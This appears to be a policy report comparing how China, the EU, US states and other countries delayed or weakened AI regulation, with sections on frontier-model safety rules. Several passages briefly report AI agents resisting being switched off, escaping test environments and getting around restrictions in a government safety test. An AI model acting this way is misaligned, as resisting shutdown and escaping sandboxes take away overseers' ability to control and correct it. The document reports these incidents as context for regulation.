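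Bad news reaches the top of this hierarchy slowly because officials at each level have reason to play down problems they might be blamed for. Top leaders may not learn how serious a problem is until it has become a crisis. Zhang sees this pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

### Alibaba, Ant and Didi

In 2015 the online retailer JD.com complained to regulators that its larger rival Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell only through Alibaba. The competition authority did not open a formal investigation until December 2020. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of the company's sales in China in 2019.

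The crackdown had begun with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate. On 2 November 2020, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of any loan made jointly with a bank. The next day, the authorities suspended Ant's stock market listing, which would have valued the company at about $320 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation ten days earlier. Zhang nonetheless rejects the view that the party simply wanted to punish private business. The central bank had been tightening its rules for such companies since 2018 because it feared having to rescue them if they failed.

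Much of the delay before the crackdown came from agencies waiting for political support, so slow-moving information does not fully explain it. The central bank knew about the risk at least two years before the crackdown, and the competition authority had heard JD.com's complaint five years before it.

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021, against the advice of Chinese regulators. Within days the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the exchange in June 2022, when its shares were worth about $2.30, down from $14 at the listing. In July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

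Large Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value over this period, though a weakening economy contributed. Zhang finds that the crackdown hardly changed competition. Alibaba and Didi lost a little market share, and new data laws raised costs most for small companies. By June 2023 more than 20 per cent of young people in the job market were unemployed, and the government was trying to restore business confidence. It had allowed Didi's app back into app stores that January. When the video game regulator published draft spending limits in December 2023, share prices fell so sharply that the regulator later removed the draft from its website.

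### Peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending websites match savers with borrowers. China's first opened in 2007, but the government did not put a national regulator in charge until 2015 or publish detailed rules until August 2016. By then Ezubao, a fraudulent platform that had advertised on state television, had taken more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) from about 900,000 people.

The 2016 rules relied on local finance offices to help supervise the platforms. They gave the platforms a year to comply, and the government then extended the deadline. In July 2018 alone, more than 100 platforms failed. Officials closed most of the rest, and the number operating fell from about 5,000 at the peak to none by mid-November 2020, according to the banking regulator. In August 2020, the regulator's chairman, Guo Shuqing, said savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion).

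Peer-to-peer lending fits Zhang's first two phases but not the third, because the government never allowed the industry to return. Leniency seems to return only if the leaders still want the industry. They wanted large internet companies for growth and jobs, but they could replace peer-to-peer lenders with banks. AI is much closer to the internet companies, since the government treats it as a source of growth and as central to its rivalry with the United States.

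### What changed between the draft and final AI rules

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final Interim Measures followed in July and took effect on 15 August. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI for the public, with no stated exemptions | Exempts research and business uses not offered to the public |
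| Security assessment before launch | Every provider | Only services able to influence public opinion |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are accurate and objective | Providers must take measures to improve data quality |
| Model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months | No deadline for retraining |
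| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of ethics | A warning or limited functions may be enough, and only for illegal acts |

The final text also dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan. It kept the requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values".

These changes meet the three-part test for regulatory restraint. The CAC had the power to adopt its draft, it narrowed the draft, and the final text lists encouraging innovation as one of its aims. Zhang concludes that the ministries responsible for industry, science and planning prevailed over the CAC.

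But some of the draft was probably unworkable. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls the demand for "true and accurate" training data and output a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The government may therefore have relaxed that demand to fix a flawed rule rather than to favour the industry. The exemption for business uses is better evidence of restraint, because the government could have regulated those uses.

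### Enforcement since 2023

Two weeks after the rules took effect, the CAC approved a first group of companies that included Baidu and SenseTime. Zhang counted eight companies in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (Zhang, 2023) and 11 in her later article. By January 2024 Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, according to Baidu's founder, and about 40 had approval. Some of the others may not have needed it because they were for business use only. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register with a local CAC office instead of obtaining a licence.

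Courts also supported the industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted a user copyright in a picture made with an image generator, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI creatively. Zhang found no case up to early 2024 in which an AI company was held responsible for harm under the new rules. She predicted that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against large AI developers, and named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, among the companies they would protect.

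That prediction has held only in part. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by rules on labelling AI-made content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that the CAC penalised two ByteDance products, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking those rules. ByteDance was therefore not immune, but labelling is a form of content control, which Zhang had always expected the CAC to enforce.

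Court rulings have departed further from her account. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, according to a column by Samm Sacks (2026) published in Arabic by Al Bayan. The ruling covers harms ranging from self-driving accidents to price discrimination. Chinese courts have also found in favour of workers who lost their jobs to AI.

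Other parts of the government are still trying to limit companies' liability. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidance on the use of data in AI. Under the draft, a company that has followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could have its liability for harmful output reduced or waived, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

### The general AI law

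China's cabinet, the State Council, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and a group of scholars published a model text that August. China still had no such law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among those the legislature adopted on 6 November.

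This delay is weaker evidence of restraint than the changes to the 2023 rules. Passing a general law requires settling disputes between many ministries, and no published document shows that leaders held it back for the sake of growth. But there are signs that growth will shape its content. Zhang places the planning agency in the group that favours growth, and Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* describes the transition periods as a way to ease the burden of compliance.

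### Early rules on AI

Sheehan reports that China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, images, audio and video, in November 2022. The second set came five days before ChatGPT was released, so it is hard to describe China as simply slow to regulate AI. Both sets require developers to file information about certain algorithms, including the data used to train them, in a government registry and to assess the algorithms' security. Officials used the registry again for the generative AI rules, so each set of rules made the next easier to write.

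Content control was a central aim of China's AI rules, but the 2021 rules also restrict price discrimination, protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Regulators added the worker protections after academics and journalists had documented the dangerous conditions of food delivery drivers.

The timing of these rules fits Zhang's cycle. The government drafted the rules on algorithms and deep synthesis during the crackdown on internet companies, and Sheehan notes that it added provisions against anti-competitive practices as that campaign went on. It relaxed the generative AI rules after the campaign ended. But Zhang's model does not explain why AI received detailed rules so early, when e-commerce had grown for years with few. She attributes the early AI rules to the CAC's fear of losing control over public debate.

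### Content control and leniency on other harms

Zhang describes China's approach as strict on information control and otherwise lenient toward the industry. The 2023 rules largely fit that description. The security assessment applies to services that can influence public opinion, and it mainly tests whether their content is acceptable to the party. A hiring system that discriminated against applicants would not need an assessment if the public could not use it.

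A government that cared only about political content would have had little reason to burden companies with the rules on human-like AI services that China issued in April 2026. The rules, which took effect in July, cover companion chatbots, which may lead users to harm or kill themselves. Sacks visited China that summer and found many companies worried about compliance. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores.

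A better explanation, suggested by Sacks, is that Chinese rules often respond to domestic incidents, because the party needs to show the public that it is listening. When Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers drew the leadership's attention. Protections for delivery workers had a similar origin. Visible harms that anger people can therefore prompt action even if they are unrelated to censorship. The government is more likely to be lenient about harms that few people notice, such as data misuse inside a company, and about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

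This also limits the comparison with elected governments. Birkland's focusing events lead to action partly through public pressure, which exists in China too. But the Chinese authorities can censor reports of an accident, so a harm may need to be larger or more direct before it forces them to act.

### What China required of frontier models by late 2026

The most serious risks of frontier models have mostly not yet hurt anyone, but Chinese officials have discussed them for years. A safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human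 control".

The third edition, published in September 2026, responds to incidents such as AI agents resisting attempts to switch them off. A CAC-linked report on frontier risks appeared the same month and recommended evaluating systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. In Zhang's model, Xi's statement matters because agency officials learn from it that working on this danger is safe for their careers. The frameworks are guidance, and a developer can ignore much of them without breaking a law.

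By late 2026 China had four main sets of requirements or proposals that affected its most capable models.

| Measure | What developers have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures of 2023 | Pass a security assessment, mainly of content, and register the algorithm if a public service can influence opinion | Binding |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other agencies |
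| Export rules, October 2026 | Register transfers of listed technologies abroad, and later obtain licences for restricted ones | Registration binding at once, list still a draft |
| Life-cycle safety standards | Manage risks and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities | Announced in November 2026 |

Of these measures, only the export draft singles out the largest models. It would restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is large enough to reach the parameter threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Commerce Ministry gave safety as a reason, including the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure. But the rule would cover transfers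 abroad, so it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to Chinese users.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that no earlier revision of the export list immediately required registration, and interprets this requirement as a way to collect data before deciding what to license. Casper and colleagues recommend the same order, with reporting duties first and limits later.

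Independent testing remained mostly optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and the government has not proposed placing permanent monitors inside AI companies. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that state bodies began building a safety benchmark for large models in the summer of 2026. The benchmark would make a testing requirement possible, but it does not impose one. The main binding check before a public launch was therefore still the assessment introduced in 2023, which tests for politically unacceptable content far more than for dangerous abilities.

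Chinese experts disagree about how much further regulation should go. In December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, opposed restrictions that would hinder development and wanted limits only on systems that can change their own goals or exceed their design, according to 72news's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation. The comparison supports safety rules, but AI developers may have less reason to ask for them. Early aircraft makers did so because crashes drove customers away, while a Chinese developer may not lose customers when someone else uses its model to attack a computer network.

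### When a correction comes too late

Zhang expects China's leaders to act decisively once a risk is clear, because failing to do so would damage their legitimacy. But she warns that by the time they see the full harm, it may be irreversible.

The frameworks since 2024 weaken one part of this warning. Chinese leaders can hear about the danger of losing control of AI from scientists, foreign companies and the press, so they don't depend on a chain of nervous officials to report it. But local officials and companies may still hide accidents or discover them late. Wang has said that developers should disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, as SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* also reports. That would address this problem, provided the government makes disclosure mandatory and punishes those who fail to comply.

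A late response can also be needlessly expensive. In the two-period example, waiting costs 10 because the government responds to a proven danger with a rule that costs 10. If it responds with a crackdown that costs 30, waiting costs

(0.2 × 40) + (0.2 × 30) = 14

An early, moderate rule still costs 12, so waiting is more expensive if a crackdown costs more than twice as much as an ordinary rule. A government that tends to overreact therefore has a reason to act early and mildly, even if no company can block a later rule.

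A crackdown also depends on regulators being able to control the technology. The CAC removed Didi from app stores within days, but leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and the planning agency intends to keep encouraging open development until 2030. The export draft would not cover open-source technology that is already public. In August 2026 Kimi K3, whose weights are public, got around restrictions in a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute. If such a model later proved dangerous, Chinese regulators could punish its developer and block services that use it, but the downloaded copies would remain.

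## Which AI rules have been delayed or weakened outside China

China's regulators rewrote their generative AI rules in three months, mostly out of public view. Governments elsewhere have tended to hold back openly, through votes, vetoes and amending laws, so their reasons are easier to check against the three-part test. The EU's postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI systems is the most fully documented case.

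### How the EU came to postpone its high-risk duties

On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Alphabet, Meta, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML had also urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

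The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that there would be no pause or grace period because the deadlines were fixed in law (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). His argument was about the law, not about whether companies and regulators would be ready in time, so the Commission could still propose new deadlines.

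On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties would begin once standards and other support tools were available, and at most 16 months later than planned, according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of negotiations. Reuters (2026) called the result "watered-down" and reported that critics saw it as caving in to Big Tech.

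The deal replaced the link to standards with fixed dates. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by the full 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys by one year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

For many products, the delay will last much longer than that. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells an applicant-screening program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, only programs first sold before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply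 by August 2030 regardless.

### Missing standards and competitiveness

The EU could have applied the rule but postponed it, so only its motive is in doubt. In the preamble to the amending law, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the legal requirement. Without standards, each company has to interpret the law itself, and each regulator may interpret it differently.

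These shortages were real. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025, and member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but many missed that deadline. In October 2026, legal consultant Andres Ojaver told a conference that member states were still setting up supervisory authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Germany had established its enforcement framework by November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). If the duties had begun in August 2026, some companies would have had obligations that no authority was ready to supervise.

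But growth was also a stated reason. When the Commission published the proposal, it said it was simplifying EU rules to make the economy "more competitive and prosperous" (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow*, 2025). After the final vote, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, said the law would create the conditions for innovation and growth. Her statement appears in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which traces the wider simplification campaign to decisions EU leaders made in October and November 2024 in response to reports on Europe's competitiveness. Neither the AI standards nor the national authorities were overdue at the time.

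Missing standards also don't explain several other changes in the same law. Lawmakers removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component and lowered the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), the European AI Forum, an industry group, welcomed the proposal and said it included many of the group's requests. Three campaign groups wrote to the Commission saying the planned changes would deregulate core elements of the Act, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*.

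Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals to weaken the rules. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that are used in sensitive areas but that the companies judge not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the requirement, but companies have to provide less information. The Commission had also proposed replacing companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage training. The final law keeps a weaker version of the companies' duty.

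The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, which suggests that implementation problems were more than a pretext. If the Commission had only wanted to spare companies, it could have proposed an unconditional later date. Lawmakers weakened that link by choosing fixed dates, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates do give companies certainty, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

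The EU also had alternatives to delay. The Commission can write common specifications itself when standards are late, and it can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority. The EU could also have let the duties begin on schedule, with a short period without fines. The missing standards and authorities made August 2026 a difficult date, and the competitiveness agenda helps explain why the EU chose a long delay over these alternatives. The case therefore meets all three conditions for restraint for the sake of growth, although the practical problems alone might have caused a shorter delay.

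The European Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It published no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and offered no options worth comparing. That argument is unconvincing for the postponement, because the Commission could have compared a 16-month delay with a six-month one. In terms of the two-period example, it estimated part of the rule's cost (C) but not the harm expected without the rule (pH). This omission matters most for the later months of the delay, because a rule prevents little harm while nobody can apply it.

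Unlike the campaign groups, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only delayed the problem. She is right that the main duties on hiring and credit systems remain in the law. If those duties are badly designed, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

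### The duties the EU did not postpone

The chief executives did not get the pause they had sought for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. The original Act included this grace period, and the Commission describes using it for technical talks with developers.

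The grace period ended on schedule on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amending law did not defer the duties on these models.

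The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

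The Commission had not yet fined a model developer. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, it was considering formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Publicly, it confirmed only that it was assessing the answers to its questions. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers such incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

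A lack of staff could also weaken enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks under the November proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission.

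Readiness and industrial interest would each have led the EU to pause its rules for high-risk systems but not its duties on models. The duties on models needed neither 27 national authorities nor finished standards, because the Commission supervises model developers itself and had a code of practice ready in July 2025. Most of the leading developers are also American, so pausing their duties would have helped European industry less. The different treatment therefore does not prove that the EU feared frontier models more.

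### The US government's campaign against state laws

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law to postpone, but the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes most provisions that do not affect spending or revenue.

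Supporters of the ban said that differing state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians. She negotiated a shorter five-year ban with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The ban would have been a clear case of holding back oversight to help an industry grow, because it contained no federal rules to replace the state laws.

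The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House published a policy framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

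Growth was an explicit reason for seeking to preempt state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

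An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has repeatedly argued this, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement stating that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The group replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. By then, the leading House bill was moving towards preempting only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

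The administration had more success pressuring individual legislatures. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, and it also provided for incident reports and whistleblower protection. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

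Utah had the power to pass the bill but did not. The quoted passages of the letter contain no economic reason, so the growth motive is likely but unproven. The defeat may be temporary. Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

### Colorado replaces a law before it takes effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 resembled the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems would have had to assess their effects and let people appeal decisions. The act was due to take effect in February 2026.

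Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 but wrote that he was concerned about its effect on an industry driving technological progress in the state. He asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They tried at a special session in August 2025, but consumer groups, technology companies and other businesses could not agree on who should be liable, so legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

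On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI law that relies mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

Colorado meets all three conditions because the legislature postponed and then narrowed an adopted law, and the governor had named the industry's progress as a concern. Failed negotiations also caused much of the first delay, and the lawsuits gave the state another reason to retreat. Colorado replaced its original duties before they applied to anyone, while the EU kept most of its high-risk duties and postponed their start date.

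### Weaker frontier laws in California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI models, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

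Besides citing a lack of empirical evidence, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models even where their use was harmless and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also warned that the bill could hold back innovation, and he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto is therefore an example of limiting oversight to protect growth, though his criticism of the size threshold would apply even if the industry were not growing.

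Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. The new law also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

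The veto of an earlier bill delayed California's rules by a year, but SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026. It keeps mainly the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend for producing evidence, and leaves out the limits on release that companies had fought hardest. California returned to auditing with new laws in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the text close to California's. Developers still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's,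 and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the country's leading technology states. Uniform rules can reduce a company's costs without reducing safety, but New York didn't need to lower fines or delay the start date to match California's law. New York clearly narrowed its law, and companies had lobbied for that. The evidence that it did so to protect growth is weaker than in California, where the governor stated that concern in his veto message.

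### Four other countries

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by December 2026. In February 2025 *The Guardian* quoted people in Labour who said ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers also planned to widen the bill to cover copyright, which had provoked a fierce dispute between technology companies and artists.

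The British case probably meets the test, although the best evidence that growth was the motive comes from anonymous sources, and the copyright dispute explains some of the delay. It is also the clearest example of a government postponing a rule for frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests these models, but developers take part voluntarily.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year and would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive uses such as health care and lending. It also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

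The government said the grace period was meant to let companies prepare and to avoid confusion. The law as a whole aims to make the country a leading AI power, so growth was part of the context, but the need to prepare is enough to explain a one-year grace period. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), which would do little to deter a large developer even without the grace period. If the government keeps extending the grace period after January 2027, that will be stronger evidence that it is holding back to promote growth.

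Japan adopted an AI law in May 2025 with no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses, give guidance and publish its findings, and companies are expected to cooperate. In early 2024, a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had drafted a stricter plan, with reporting duties and penalties for developers of the most advanced models. The government chose the lighter law, saying it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Japan fits the test well because a concrete alternative existed and the government's declared aim was growth.

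India decided against a new AI law in guidelines its technology ministry published in November 2025. The drafting committee reviewed the risks and concluded that existing laws on data protection, consumers and online content could deal with many of the harms for now. Under the guidelines, officials should also prefer responsible innovation to caution when other considerations are equal.

This is closer to a reasoned finding that no rule is needed than to a postponement, because the committee listed the dangers and the laws that cover them. But its preference for innovation will have influenced how it judged the gaps in those laws. In February 2026 India also required platforms to label AI-made images, audio and video, and gave them less time to remove illegal content.

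### How far the pattern holds

The table applies the test to each case as it stood in December 2026.

| Case | What changed, and who changed it | Stated reason | Was growth among the reasons? | Were frontier duties treated differently? | Restraint for growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems | Parliament and Council postponed duties by 12 to 16 months | Late standards and authorities, competitiveness | Yes | Yes, enforcement began on schedule | Yes, with another cause |
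| US moratorium | House approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Senate rejected it | Avoiding differing state laws, competing with China | Yes | No, the ban would have covered them too | Attempted |
| US Order 14365 and framework | President ordered lawsuits and funding limits, then asked Congress to preempt | A single light national standard | Yes | No general exemption | Attempted |
| Utah HB 286 | State Senate did not pass it after a White House letter | White House called it unfixable | Probably | The bill targeted them | Unproven |
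| Colorado | Legislature postponed, then replaced its law | Improving the law, protecting innovation | Yes | The law had none | Yes, with other causes |
| California | Governor vetoed SB 1047, then signed a narrower law | Flawed threshold, lack of evidence, innovation | Yes | Both bills targeted them | Yes, in part |
| New York | Governor and legislature weakened the RAISE Act | A common standard with California | Not clearly | The law targets them | Unproven |
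| UK | Government has not published its promised bill | Alignment with the US and investment, according to party sources | Reportedly | The promised bill targeted them | Probably |
| South Korea | Government suspended fines for at least a year | Time to prepare | In the background | No, fines are suspended for them too | Unproven |
| Japan | Government chose a law without penalties | Making Japan friendly to AI | Yes | It dropped a plan for them | Yes |
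| India | Government decided against a new law | Existing laws are enough for now, innovation | Yes | No | Mostly a reasoned finding |

Growth was a stated or probable reason in most of these cases, in countries with very different politics, but it was rarely the only one. The EU and South Korea needed time to prepare, Colorado's legislators could not agree, and Britain's ministers were held up by copyright issues. These problems would probably have caused some delay even if the industry had not been growing. They explain less well why some rules were weakened, as when Colorado dropped testing requirements and California dropped audits, because a government that only needs time can postpone a rule without weakening it.

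This list also overstates how often governments retreat, because it consists largely of rules known to have been delayed or weakened. Dagher's sample of financial crashes has the same flaw. The trade association that campaigns for preemption counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway. A fair estimate of how often governments hold back would have to include such laws and follow each one until its duties applied.

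Frontier rules did not fare consistently better or worse than rules on the use of AI. The EU did not postpone them when it delayed other rules, while California and New York weakened theirs before adoption but kept them. Britain never published its bill, Japan dropped its stricter plan, and Utah's bill failed under White House pressure. The frontier laws that passed mostly required developers to disclose information and seldom limited what they could release. Lawmakers could therefore regulate the most capable models without costing companies much income.

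## How military value and security risk pull the timing in opposite directions

A government regulating a dual-use technology worries about military value and security risk as well as companies' income. It has reason to hold back because a rule that slows the country's own developers may let a rival state get a military capability first. But it also has reason to act early, because without a rule, the same rival or a criminal group may turn the technology against the country that built it.

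The two-period example can include both. Let v be what a country loses to its rival in each period that a rule slows its developers. Let w be the extra harm that hostile users do in each period without a rule, if the technology is dangerous. The rule now costs 10 + v per period and the harm is 40 + w. The probability of danger is still 0.2, so regulating at once is cheaper if

0.2 × (40 + w) > 10 + v, or w > 10 + 5v

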